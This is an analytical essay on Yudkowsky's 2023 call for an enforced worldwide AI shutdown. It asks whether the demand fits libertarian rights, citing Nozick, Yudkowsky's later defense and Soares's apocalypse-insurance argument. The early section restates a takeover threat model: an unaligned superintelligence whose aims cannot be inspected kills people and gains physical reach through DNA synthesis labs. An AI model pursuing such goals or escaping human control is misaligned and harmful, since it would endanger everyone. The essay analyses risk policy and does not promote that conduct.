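# The 2023 Call for an Enforced International AI Shutdown as a Catastrophe Exception to Libertarian Rights

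## What the op-ed demanded and which libertarian rule it seems to break

The 2023 call for an enforced international AI shutdown is a proposal to stop training the largest artificial intelligence systems worldwide, indefinitely, and to back the stop with military force if necessary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, made the proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an opinion piece that TIME magazine published on 29 March 2023. Libertarian thought shaped Yudkowsky's outlook, so the proposal sits oddly with his politics. Libertarians presume that state force is wrong until someone shows otherwise, and few policies would need more of it than this one.

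One way to hold both positions is to claim a catastrophe exception, meaning that a right which normally forbids an act gives way when only that act will avert a disaster. This is an interpretation, as Yudkowsky does not use the phrase in the op-ed. He may not need the exception, since some libertarians think that building a machine that might kill everyone is already an act people may use force to stop.

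### The open letter and the reply

Yudkowsky was answering *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute dates 22 March 2023. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. (A training run is the computation that produces an AI model; for the largest models it occupies thousands of specialized chips.) The institute is a nonprofit whose cofounders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype (Fortune, 2023). When the press began covering the letter a week later, Business Insider counted 1,125 signatures, including Elon Musk's and Steve Wozniak's. The count on the institute's page has since reached 31,810.

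The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the six-month pause as a narrow measure that implied no ban on AI research in general or on systems already on the market. Laboratories would spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signatories also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories failed to stop quickly, and new regulators to track highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. A strict libertarian could already object to both the moratorium and the new regulators.

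The Future of Life Institute has also since moved somewhat closer to Yudkowsky's position. Its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

Yudkowsky wrote that he respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. He did not sign because he thought they were "understating the seriousness of the situation" and asking for too little. More than sixty years had passed between the first work on artificial intelligence and the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could easily take half that time, or at least thirty years. He said he would have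 backed a six-month pause if anyone had a plan that needed only six months, but he knew of no such plan.

### The premise that carries the demand

Yudkowsky expects that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die." He argues roughly as follows. Developers train a modern AI system instead of writing it line by line, and the result is an enormous array of numbers that nobody can read. They therefore cannot check what the system is aiming at, and they do not know how to make it care about people. Getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend is called the problem of alignment. A system that did not care about people could kill them without hating them, because it would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies.

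He also thinks people could not win the conflict that followed, and compares it to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human champion. He argues that such a system would not stay confined to computers for long, because laboratories already make proteins from DNA sequences sent by email, and it could use them to begin acting in the physical world.

Engineers normally learn from failure. When a bridge falls, they study the wreck and build a better one. If the first superintelligence goes wrong in the way Yudkowsky fears, nobody will be left to do the same. He adds that no one can calculate in advance where the dangerous threshold lies, so a laboratory might cross it without noticing. States therefore can't let training continue and halt it just short of the danger. The ban has to start well below that point, so it will stop some training runs that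 would have hurt nobody.

In the op-ed, Yudkowsky supports these steps mostly with analogies and with his statement that many researchers who know the subject expect the same outcome. He puts no number on the risk, but he describes extinction as "the obvious thing that would happen," which implies an estimate far above an even chance. The demand makes sense as a response to a probability that high, but someone who put the risk at one in fifty would be weighing a different question.

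### The demand, clause by clause

The op-ed's central demand is an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on new large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Yudkowsky rules out exceptions because, if the United States goes first, China has to be able to see that the Americans are giving something up and not seeking an advantage, and exempting the Pentagon would destroy that impression. He says that if he could write the laws freely, he might allow one exception, for AI systems trained only to solve problems in biology, without text from the internet, and not to the point where they start talking or planning. He would drop even this exception if it complicated matters.

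He also wants to shut down the large GPU clusters that already exist. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which companies train AI models, and a cluster is many of them wired together in a data center. So the demand covers machines that companies bought and ran legally, as well as future projects.

Yudkowsky next calls for a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a system, to be lowered over the years. Researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, so the same amount of computation yields a more capable system each year. If, purely for illustration, better methods halved the computation a given system needs every twelve months, a ceiling that just blocks the system today would have to drop to one thirty-second of its present level within five years to keep blocking it. Yudkowsky names neither a starting level nor a rate. But a falling ceiling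 affects more and more owners, and a rule that begins with a handful of companies could end up binding universities and small firms.

To keep the forbidden work from moving abroad, he calls for immediate agreements among states and for tracking all GPUs sold. If intelligence agencies report that a country that hasn't signed is building a GPU cluster, he says the allied states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." A rogue data center here is one used for large training runs in defiance of the international ban.

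Finally, Yudkowsky wants diplomats to state openly that preventing extinction by AI is a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers will "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. He clarified two days later that he meant the risk of retaliation by the other side, and that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first.

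Yudkowsky does not say which agency would run the register of chips, how much evidence would be needed to order a strike, or what condition would end the ban. A statute or treaty would need these details. Their absence is unsurprising in an op-ed, but anyone who judges the demand by libertarian standards has to guess at the safeguards, and much of the later disagreement comes from people guessing differently.

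### How it reached the public

The essay came up at a White House briefing the day after publication. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), a reporter first asked about the six-month letter and whether the government would regulate AI. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identifies him as the network's Peter Doocy. Jean-Pierre pointed to the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles from October 2022, and to a "comprehensive process" under way. Doocy then cited an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who said that without an indefinite pause everyone on Earth would die. "Would you agree that does not sound good?" he asked, to laughter, and then added, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre repeated that a process was in place and called the question dramatic. The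 next reporter described her own question as "a little more serious" and asked about an American journalist in Russian custody.

Nobody in that exchange mentioned airstrikes, chip tracking or any other means of enforcement. Futurism, however, led its coverage with the bombing of data centers and told readers that Yudkowsky wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary." That phrase was Futurism's, and Yudkowsky had named particular means, all of them acts of governments. So part of the public heard the prediction without the policy, while another part heard the most violent line of the policy with little of the prediction meant to justify it. Neither group was well placed to ask whether the prediction could justify the policy.

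### The rule against starting force

Most libertarians accept some version of a presumption against initiating force. A person may use force to resist or punish an attack but may not use it first, and the same limits apply to governments. The best-known academic version of this idea is in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which opens with the claim that individuals have rights and that "there are things no person or group may do to them."

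Nozick treated these rights as side constraints, meaning that they limit what anyone may do to a person, even for the sake of a better overall result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, W is about to murder X, Y and Z, and A can prevent it only by killing B, who has done nothing. Someone who simply wanted as few murders as possible would tell A to kill B, since one death is better than three. Nozick says A must not, because the right against being killed forbids A to kill B even to reduce the total number of killings.

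Nozick's reason is that persons are separate. An individual may accept pain at the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, because the same individual benefits. Society is not a larger individual who can make that trade. When B dies for X, Y and Z, B is harmed and other people benefit, and Nozick thinks talk of the "overall social good" only hides this. An introduction from Essential Scholars (2022) makes the same point by saying that the constraints protect each person's capacity to form a plan for a life and act on it.

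Rights this strong leave little room for government. Nozick defended only a "nightwatchman" state, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* describes as police, courts and an army that protect people and their property. According to that account, the state may tax citizens for these services, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Nozick as ruling out even those taxes. Since scholars disagree about whether his theory permits a tax to fund the police, a worldwide register of computer chips is far outside it.

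But this strictness is hard to sustain as the numbers grow. Many people who agree that A should not kill B to save three people will hesitate if killing B would save a million, or everyone. Nozick saw the problem and asked in a footnote whether side constraints still hold when breaking one would avert what he called "catastrophic moral horror," but he left the question open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes him for never explaining why rights should otherwise always win. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on Nozick's book, argues more sharply that he slides from claiming that rights hold "to some extent" to claiming that they hold "entirely." If the critics are right, the catastrophe exception would fill a gap already in libertarian theory, one that its most famous defender noticed.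 But Nozick did not endorse the exception, and his footnote doesn't say how large or how certain the disaster would have to be.

Extinction also differs from the example with A and B because B dies so that others may live, whereas forbidding a company to train a superintelligence would, if Yudkowsky is right, save its own staff and owners along with everyone else. For Nozick, that benefit would not by itself justify the ban. He rejected forcing people to do things for their own good as well as for the good of others, because a right protects choices, including bad ones. Someone may therefore gamble with his own life if he puts nobody else at risk, but the company would be gambling with everyone's life.

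All of this concerns rights-based libertarians, who oppose most state action because it violates people's rights, whatever its results. Consequentialist libertarians oppose most state action because it tends to do more harm than good. The economists Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman seem closer to this second group, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither favored natural rights theory. Consequentialist libertarians have no side constraint to suspend, so strictly speaking they need no catastrophe exception. The proposal must instead overcome their well-founded suspicion that officials know less than they think and that the powers officials take in an emergency tend to outlast it. They can be argued with about likely benefits and harms, whereas a rights-based libertarian would first need to be shown that the owner of the data center has done something that makes him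 a fair target.

### Where the demand presses on the rule

A company that buys ten thousand chips, houses them in its own building and uses them to train an AI system has not yet attacked anyone or stolen anything. The moratorium forbids the training in advance for every owner above the computing ceiling, including those whose systems would have turned out harmless, because according to Yudkowsky no one can tell beforehand which ones those are. Closing existing clusters goes further, because it stops people from using property they acquired without breaking any rule.

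Tracking GPU sales would cover more buyers. People buy GPUs to play games, render films and model the weather, so a register of all GPUs sold would include many who could not carry out a large training run. Rights-based libertarians can accept that police may watch someone they have grounds to suspect, but this register would record everyone who buys a GPU, whether or not there is any reason to suspect them.

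The airstrike is the hardest demand to reconcile with this rule. Engineers, guards and cleaners work in data centers, and other people live near them. Most of them would have had no say in what the machines were computing, so their position is close to B's in the example above. Yudkowsky aims this clause at countries that have not signed the treaty, so the treaty cannot supply their consent. Even in countries that have signed, a rights-based libertarian would deny that a government's signature commits each of its citizens. Nozick held that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on." The nuclear clause raises the same problem for whole populations on both sides, who would bear a risk of death for a policy that few of them helped choose.

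Yudkowsky's refusal to exempt armies and intelligence services, however, is about as libertarian as a global ban can be. An exemption would leave the most powerful technology in the world with the institutions that libertarians trust least. But the same governments would still enforce the ban, and they would keep their air forces to do it.

Yudkowsky doesn't address these objections in the op-ed. He never mentions libertarianism or discusses the rights of the people his ban would restrain. He uses the word "rights" only in an aside about AI systems, which might one day turn out to be conscious and "ought to have rights and shouldn't be owned." He comes closest to the language of consent near the end, where he writes that those who will die include "children who did not choose this and did not do anything wrong," which a libertarian could also say of the people who live next to a rogue data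 center.

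## Yudkowsky's defense: force that is lawful, predictable and avoidable

Yudkowsky did not discuss libertarianism in the op-ed, but he answered libertarian critics on Twitter soon afterwards and returned to them at length three years later. Both times he granted that the ban rests on force. He thinks this force differs in an important way from other violence because it comes from known governments, follows known rules, and can be avoided by obeying them.

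### The politics he started from

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) recalls reading as a child the American humorist P. J. O'Rourke's line that all tax revenue comes from "holding a gun to somebody's head." People who don't pay their taxes get a fine, people who don't pay the fine go to jail, and guards shoot the ones who try to escape. Yudkowsky took from this that "Government is violence," and that nobody should forget this, even though the violence might be rightful.

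His adult politics stayed close to this. In *Is That Your True Rejection?*, Yudkowsky (2011) called himself a "government-distrusting minarchist," among a dozen other things. A minarchist wants something like Nozick's nightwatchman state. The essay replied to the writer Michael Shermer, who had used research on how changeable human traits are to support libertarianism. Yudkowsky doubted that this research was anyone's real reason for being a libertarian. He asked whether he would stop being a minarchist if traits like IQ turned out to be 90 percent hereditary rather than 50 percent, and clearly thought he would not. His own libertarian leanings came from governments' long record of being incompetent, indifferent or malevolent.

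That is a belief about how governments behave, not a side constraint, and a large enough danger could outweigh it. On this evidence, Yudkowsky is closer to the consequentialist libertarians than to Nozick, and he may have had no absolute rule to suspend when he wrote the op-ed.

In 2026 Yudkowsky placed himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians." Brink Lindsey had used the word "liberaltarians," which joins "liberal" and "libertarian," as the title of an essay that Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* calls controversial. The essay proposed that American libertarians ally themselves with liberals. Robert Heinlein was the American science fiction novelist who wrote *Starship Troopers*. The novelist David Brin (2015) finds the clearest statement of Heinlein's politics in *Beyond This Horizon* and argues that compassion and pragmatism set limits to his libertarianism. If Brin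 is right, an admirer of Heinlein could support some uses of the state without feeling that he had abandoned his politics.

Yudkowsky's distrust of politicians has also eased a little. He says that when he was asked about a proposed national ban on new data centers, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data center in another country. The proposal's backers later added a limit on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He thinks his reply may have influenced them, and says that politicians are sometimes "a lot more sensible" than the "angry libertarian literature" of his youth had led him to expect. A libertarian who worries about a worldwide register of chips would want more evidence than this one anecdote.

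### Admitting that law rests on force

After the op-ed, many readers accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. He replied on Twitter that Heinlein and George Orwell, whom he described as great political writers of the right and the left, had taught him to admit that politics rests on force.

People who defy a law go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they run. A treaty that works may require sanctions that starve families, or a war. Orwell thought that totalitarian governments hid such violence behind vague words, so that the public would support brutal policies without anyone having to justify the harm. In a 1946 essay he gave the example of officials who bombed defenseless villages and called it pacification. Heinlein thought that unarmed citizens should not feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who carry guns on their behalf. He also thought that meat eaters should be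 willing to go to a farm and try killing a chicken. By these standards, anyone who wants an enforced ban ought to write the word "airstrike," as Yudkowsky did in TIME.

He said that people who think the ban doesn't justify the force it would require are free to say so, and that he had been frank about that force partly to help them make their case. He objected to critics who quoted his frankness as if it were incitement. In his view, they were punishing him for following Orwell's and Heinlein's rule, and the professed libertarians among them "ought to be ashamed of themselves." The practical worry is that if admitting the airstrikes brings this much trouble, the next person to propose a treaty will leave them out, and the public will hear even less about what the treaty might involve.

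Some libertarians can accept all of this and still object. They call taxes and drug laws violent too, so they aren't singling out Yudkowsky's treaty. His answer is mostly about ordinary usage. When people say they don't endorse violence, they don't mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that all taxation must end. His example is a city councilor who enforces rules against building new housing. Yudkowsky thinks those rules are wrong, but he also thinks that shooting the councilor would harm society, and that the killer would be misusing the language if he said the councilor had been violent first. This seems right about how people use the word, and it explains why "Yudkowsky calls for violence" misleads a reader who takes it to mean a truck bomb. But ordinary usage doesn't settle whether the councilor was entitled to stop the building.

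Yudkowsky did not claim that all lawful force is good or that all unlawful force is bad. He said that someone could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

Yudkowsky also conceded, in a point his defenders tend to pass over, that threatening such things and never having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. He thought this put him closer to Heinlein, and guessed that Orwell would care more about how many people actually died, or actually became poorer because of a tax or regulation. He said that both men had a point and that this made him a centrist. The label therefore describes his position between the two writers on the morality of threats, not a retreat from minarchism.

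The concession makes the ban harder to defend. If Yudkowsky was right in 2023, governments that threaten an airstrike for thirty years and never order one still need a justification nearly as strong as if they had ordered it, so supporters of a treaty gain little by arguing, as they often do, that a credible threat would make bombing unnecessary.

### Few sources, learnable rules, and a way out

Yudkowsky posted the longer defense on 13 April 2026 on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around his essays. He expected his fellow liberaltarians to scoff at it, since they see no deep moral difference between a tax collector and a bandit, though he thinks most other people do.

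Yudkowsky starts from how force works in a "high-functioning ideal state," which he says not every actual country is. In such a state, only the country, state, county and city may use force, and they publish rules that even a rather dull person can learn. Someone who obeys by paying his taxes can count on not being shot over them, whereas bandits offer no such assurance. Yudkowsky grants that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it, but argues that in the years before, a person who knows where force might come from can arrange his life to avoid it.

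Years before his concern with AI treaties, Yudkowsky argued that a legal system exists "to provide a predictable environment in which people can optimize their own futures." His preference for predictable force over unpredictable force is also familiar in libertarian thought. Hayek valued the rule of law for much the same reason, since people who know in advance how the government will use its powers can make their own plans.

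The law he wants in the 2026 essay has a somewhat different shape from the one in the op-ed. His institute has drafted a treaty, which he summarizes as collecting the expensive specialized chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centers and allowing their use only under international supervision. He says it would be beneath his dignity, as someone who read Heinlein and Orwell as a child, to pretend that this doesn't invoke force. But he thinks nearly everyone could avoid that force without noticing, because very few people were ever going to spend billions of dollars smuggling chips and building an illegal data center. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would have to fear only the governments he already lives under, with one more thing that they forbid him to do. (Yudkowsky wrote this after someone had attacked Altman's house, and he also argues in the essay that private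 violence could not stop AI.)

This defense fits a little awkwardly with his 2023 concession. If threatening force is nearly as bad as using it, it is unclear why it should matter so much that people can avoid the force. One way to reconcile the two is to read him as discussing what people who make a threat must answer for in 2023, and what it is like to live under one in 2026. A threat can be serious enough to need a strong justification and still be far easier to live with than a gang.

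### How far the harm reaches

The essay also gives a three-step rule for deciding who may regulate what, which Yudkowsky offers as his general political philosophy.

Yudkowsky argues that if a company's product endangers only customers who buy it voluntarily and understand the risk, the matter is "by strong default" between the company and the customer. If the product might kill someone standing near the customer, as cigarette smoke might, it becomes a regional matter. Different cities and countries can try different laws, and people can decide where to live. If the product kills people on the other side of the planet, it becomes a matter for international negotiations and treaties. Yudkowsky puts superintelligence in this last category because a data center in Iceland could produce the system that kills everyone, however strict the laws are elsewhere.

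The rule starts from the libertarian default that willing adults may take their own risks, and it involves larger governments only as the danger spreads to people who did not agree to it. It does not mention AI or extinction, so Yudkowsky doesn't need a special exemption for AI if he applies the rule consistently.

There is some evidence that he does. In February 2023, before the op-ed, he wrote on Twitter that he had previously supported an international ban on gain-of-function research, which alters viruses or bacteria so that they spread more easily or do more harm. He acknowledged that this meant favoring, in principle, police action or even military force to shut down laboratories working on "superpathogens." In the same post, he said he would back a treaty against large AI training runs with all his heart. In another comment, he had told people who were hopeful about AI policy to win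 a ban on gain-of-function research first, as the easier case.

The two cases are similar. Researchers in a pathogen laboratory don't want to hurt anyone, and most of their experiments never will. But if a virus escapes, it can kill people on other continents, and a ban imposed after the escape comes too late. A ban on training runs would also stop well-meaning people. The main difference is that people have seen a virus spread around the world but have never seen a superintelligence.

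The middle step will bother stricter libertarians, many of whom would let bar owners set their own smoking rules. Yudkowsky trusts regional laws because people can move away from the ones they dislike. Nozick would have given this little weight, since he rejected tacit consent, but being able to leave does at least help restrain a government. At the third step, no one can emigrate because the ban is worldwide, so "avoidable" can only mean that people avoid the force by obeying. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that no one can emigrate from a superintelligence either, and that is a good reply if he is right about the danger.

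The rule also covers only which governments should decide, not how much force they may use. Carbon dioxide from a coal plant warms the whole planet, so under the rule it belongs in treaties, and governments have tried to deal with it that way. Nobody proposes to bomb the coal plants of a country that doesn't join. AI and engineered pathogens differ in how many people might die and how little chance there would be to correct the mistake. So the rule can reconcile the treaty with Yudkowsky's ordinary politics, but not the airstrike. The argument for the airstrike has to rest on the size of the catastrophe, much as it would in a catastrophe exception, although it would then cover any threat of that size.

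### Why predictability is not enough

Yudkowsky acknowledges that "Laws can still be bad laws." His examples are a peasant who must hand over two thirds of the harvest and gets little in return, and a tenant whose rent is huge because the law forbids building more housing. Both can predict and avoid the force against them, so they are better off than if armed men came at random, but the laws are still unjust.

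MacDonald (2026), in *Vigilantism and the Rule of Law*, distinguishes formal, procedural and substantive elements of the rule of law. In the usual sense of these terms, the formal elements concern the form of the rules, such as whether they are public, general and fixed in advance. The procedural elements concern how officials apply the rules, such as whether an accused person gets a hearing before an impartial judge. The substantive elements concern whether the rules respect people's rights. Yudkowsky's argument from predictability is almost entirely about the formal elements. A published ceiling on computing power would satisfy these fairly well, even if governments lowered it every year, provided they announced the schedule. He says much less about the procedural elements. A company might know the limit exactly and still have no way to contest an intelligence agency's incorrect report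 that the company had exceeded it.

*Arguments vs. Wisdom in Political Philosophy* (Cato Unbound, 2013) offers another way to distinguish what is lawful from what is just. It defends the state against the anarchist philosopher Michael Huemer, arguing that states may have a right to rule even if their subjects have no duty to obey every rule. On that view, a libertarian could accept that governments may pass laws about AI and still deny that anyone must obey a law enforcing the shutdown. Whether he should obey it depends on the law's purpose.

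Yudkowsky's 2011 essay tests a reason by asking whether the person would change his mind if it turned out to be false. If state force proved no more predictable than any other kind, Yudkowsky would probably still want the ban, because he would still expect everyone to die without it. But if a superintelligence could harm only the people who had chosen to buy it, his own rule would leave the decision to the company and its customers, and there would be no case for a treaty. So his real reason for wanting the ban is the danger, and he uses the predictability argument to make the ban tolerable.

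Even with a clear warning, the force Yudkowsky defends is much easier to avoid for the people who made the decision than for some of the people it might kill. He writes that force against Altman should be "avoidable to him, and avoided by him," and a chief executive who knows the law can stay within it. A government that let the owners build a rogue data center can avoid an airstrike by shutting it down, but a cleaner on the night shift there can escape only by quitting or by hearing a warning in time. Yudkowsky wants the allied states to say very clearly in advance what they will do, which would help if the warning reached the staff and not just the foreign ministry.

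The claim that the force would be lawful is also weakest when the target is a state that hasn't signed the treaty. Yudkowsky conceded in 2023 that most international agreements bind only the states that sign them, and that it would be extraordinary for an alliance to strike a non-signatory. The legal theorist Paul Gowder, replying to critics of his account of the rule of law, lists as an open problem what the rule of law implies for relations between members of a political community and nonmembers. A government that refused to sign has not accepted the rule being enforced. The alliance can warn it, which would make the strike predictable, but a warning doesn't create a law that binds that government.

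### States without law, and law without states

One commenter on the 2026 essay agreed that predictable punishment under known norms is better than chaotic vigilantism, but rejected the premise that states supply the predictable punishment and everyone else the vigilantism. He argued that Parliament's use of force against Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because Parliament kept to norms that the king was violating, not because it was part of the state. He added that states often use force capriciously, by making exceptions to their own rules or prosecuting selectively, and that some actively suppress the trust people would need to enforce norms without them.

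The objection seems correct but limited, and Yudkowsky partly anticipates it when he restricts his account to high-functioning states. Parliament is a convenient example, however, because it was an old institution with its own procedures and soon had an army. Gowder gives a darker example, the racist mobs of the Jim Crow South. He says that lawless power held by people outside the state is perhaps the hardest problem for his theory. Those mobs also claimed to be enforcing the norms of their towns. MacDonald says the first defense of vigilantes that comes to mind is similar, that they ignore the rule of law for a time in order to uphold it. A group's belief that it is enforcing norms is therefore poor evidence that it is acting lawfully, even when the group is a government.

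Yudkowsky can give up the premise and still defend the ban, because he needs only the narrower claim that only states acting together could apply one rule everywhere on Earth. But that claim is about what would work, and states could enforce the ban effectively without acting lawfully.

Another commenter, who lives in Russia, explained why he had found Yudkowsky's distinction so hard to grasp. Russian laws, he wrote, are often so broad that everyone breaks them. The felony of fraud, for example, covers almost any commerce. The authorities can therefore pick whom to punish and call it the rule of law, and nobody can avoid such force by obeying. He wondered how a ban could work in countries like his, but gave a reason to think it might work no worse there. When the state regulator failed to block VPNs by technical means, the government ordered technology companies to cut off customers who used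 them, and the companies started doing so. Such a government could probably close a data center within a day if its leader took the danger seriously, though the owner would have no more protection from arbitrary force than before.

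## The argument that no exception is needed: extinction risk as a harm imposed on others

Yudkowsky defends the ban by describing what its force would be like for the people living under it, while Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focuses on what the data center's owner is doing to everyone else. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), which he posted on LessWrong as So8res eight months after the op-ed, Soares argues that wanting AI shut down is consistent with a principled belief in free markets, because a developer who gambles with other people's lives is already taking something from them. If he is right, a libertarian can object to the training on ordinary grounds, without a catastrophe exception.

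### From a fist to lead dust

Soares starts from the old saying that your right to swing your fists ends where my nose begins. Libertarians need no exception to forbid punching, since their rule against starting force already does. The case is less clear when a neighbor opens a factory and its lead dust threatens your child's health. The neighbor has a right to run a factory and doesn't mean to hurt anyone. Soares says that a common libertarian answer is to charge him for the damage, which economists call an externality, meaning harm that an activity imposes on people who did not agree to it. If the bill is large enough, the neighbor will look for another metal or a way to contain the dust.

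Billing fails when the damage exceeds everything the neighbor owns. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, an article about frontier AI, calls this "judgment-proofness" and lists it among the distortions that affect whether insurance reduces harm. Soares's remedy is to make people insure themselves. Suppose a hundred people each have a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth ten times what they own. On average one of them will cause it, and the group can cover the bill if each person gives up a tenth of their property. Someone who takes the same risk without insurance keeps any winnings but leaves other people with the loss if things go badly. Soares calls this "just theft with extra steps" and thinks a free market depends on preventing it as much as on preventing burglary.

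Ordinary insurance doesn't work for extinction, because an insurer who expects to die along with the claimants can sell the policy for almost nothing. Soares concludes that the developer must pay, in advance, every person he puts at risk. He calls this apocalypse insurance, although a commenter on his essay objected that a policy that pays out in advance isn't insurance. The payment is closer to buying permission. Soares compares it to airplanes, which have a small chance of crashing into the houses below. A strict libertarian might charge the airlines a tiny sum for that risk, and both sides could be happy with the trade. A developer who can't offer everyone enough to make the trade worthwhile should stop.

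### What the bill would come to

Soares gives no prices, but a made-up example shows the scale. Suppose a training run has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and price each life at $10 million. The developer would owe each person $100,000, or $800 trillion in total, which is roughly seven years of world economic output. If the chance were one in a million, he would owe each person $10, or $80 billion in total, which a very large company might be able to raise. The same principle would therefore stop the first developer but let the second proceed if he paid.

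Economists infer values like the $10 million price from small risks. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job with a one-in-10,000 chance of killing them, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for each expected death, but none of them has agreed to die for that sum. As the risk grows, the price rises faster than the risk, because people can't use money after they die, and at some point they will refuse any sum. One commenter on the essay would take a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any amount if they already had $50 million. One such person could stop a developer who needs everyone's agreement.

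People also accept dangerous work partly to provide for their families, but a payment can't help a family that would die too. So $800 trillion is probably too low even for a 1 percent risk.

The $800 trillion sum also counts only people who are alive now. Soares leaves open whether people who would never be born have a stake, and who would bill developers on their behalf. In his ideal scheme, the premium would depend on the "cosmic endowment," meaning everything that humanity and its descendants could one day make of the universe, which is worth far more than $800 trillion. A consequentialist libertarian has good reason to count this loss, but a rights-based libertarian may not, since it is hard to say whose rights a developer violates if the person never exists. The rights-based version of the argument doesn't need to count these people, though, because it can rely on the rights of the 8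 billion people already alive.

Another commenter on the essay calculated what AI companies would owe for the risk, starting from an estimate by superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, of a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100. If the world is worth twenty years of its output and the companies pay in 77 yearly installments, they owe about $100 billion a year. But on the same terms, anyone whose actions had even a one-in-25-million chance of ending the world would owe $1 million a year. The commenter also found a loophole that would let a company planning to keep a tenth of the universe for itself more than cover what it owed, on paper, by offering to keep only 9 percent, even though the danger to everyone would be unchanged.

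Soares agreed that the scheme was underspecified and said he was defending a principle, not proposing a policy. That is fair, but if nobody can calculate the payment, "pay or stop" means "stop," and somebody must have the authority to order the stop.

### Why he still turns to governments

Soares would prefer to do without violence. In what he describes as a saner world, people would refuse to trade with a developer who wouldn't pay, much as they would with a known thief. Such a penalty can work. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes how oil tankers must carry liability insurance to dock at nearly all major oil facilities. When tankers carrying Iranian oil lost that insurance, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports plummeted without any attack on the ships. But the insurers had withdrawn because of Western sanctions, so government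 action caused even this refusal to trade.

Nobody has built a private system that could charge AI developers for the risk of extinction. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues that traditional insurance can't handle the extreme risks of the most advanced AI, and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds might pay for a disaster that left survivors, but they would help no one in the event of extinction, which is the case that worries Soares.

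So he asks for a worldwide shutdown enforced by states, and he doesn't sound hopeful about it. He writes that he spent years on technical research partly because he did not expect government intervention to work. The research "hasn't panned out," and he turns to governments as a last resort because they are "the tools we have." (Whether an alliance of states could make a ban hold is a separate problem.)

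Enforcement might reintroduce the exception. One commenter on Soares's essay asked who would jail a researcher who refused to buy the insurance and built the AI anyway, and why that enforcer wouldn't be "a state by other name." This isn't much of a problem for a minarchist, who thinks the state exists to stop crimes such as theft. If reckless training is a kind of theft, the police may close the laboratory on the same grounds. But a libertarian anarchist thinks the state itself violates rights. Telling him that governments are the only tools available amounts to arguing from necessity, which brings back the catastrophe exception.

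The shutdown also goes further than the principle behind it. Under apocalypse insurance, a company whose system carried a one-in-a-million risk could pay its $80 billion and continue, but the op-ed's moratorium would stop it anyway. Soares could answer that nobody today can show a system is that safe, and he may well be right. But then the ban on that company rests on other people's uncertainty about what it is doing, and libertarians have argued for fifty years about whether such uncertainty is enough to justify a ban.

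### Nozick's search for a line

In his chapter on prohibition, compensation and risk in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick came surprisingly close to Soares's scheme. He asked why a society shouldn't allow any violation of rights as long as the violator pays afterward. Part of his answer was that people would live in fear. Someone who hears that a man broke his arm in a fall and collected $2,000 may think the man was lucky. But if a stranger says he might break that person's arm next month, and will pay $2,000 if he does, the person will spend the month afraid. Others will be afraid too, and those who are never injured will get no compensation for their fear. Nozick also thought it unfair that a violator who pays only enough to make up for the injury keeps the whole benefit, since the victim might have bargained for a share beforehand. And if no payment can make up for an injury, a rule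 that allows it only with full compensation prohibits it in practice.

These are reasons for banning assault, but a risky act may hurt nobody. Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. One could set a limit on expected harm, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing a penny is a violation, so the limit can't be higher than a penny. If a life is again valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected harm of one cent. A limit that low would forbid much of ordinary life, and Nozick acknowledged that he had found no principled place to set a higher one.

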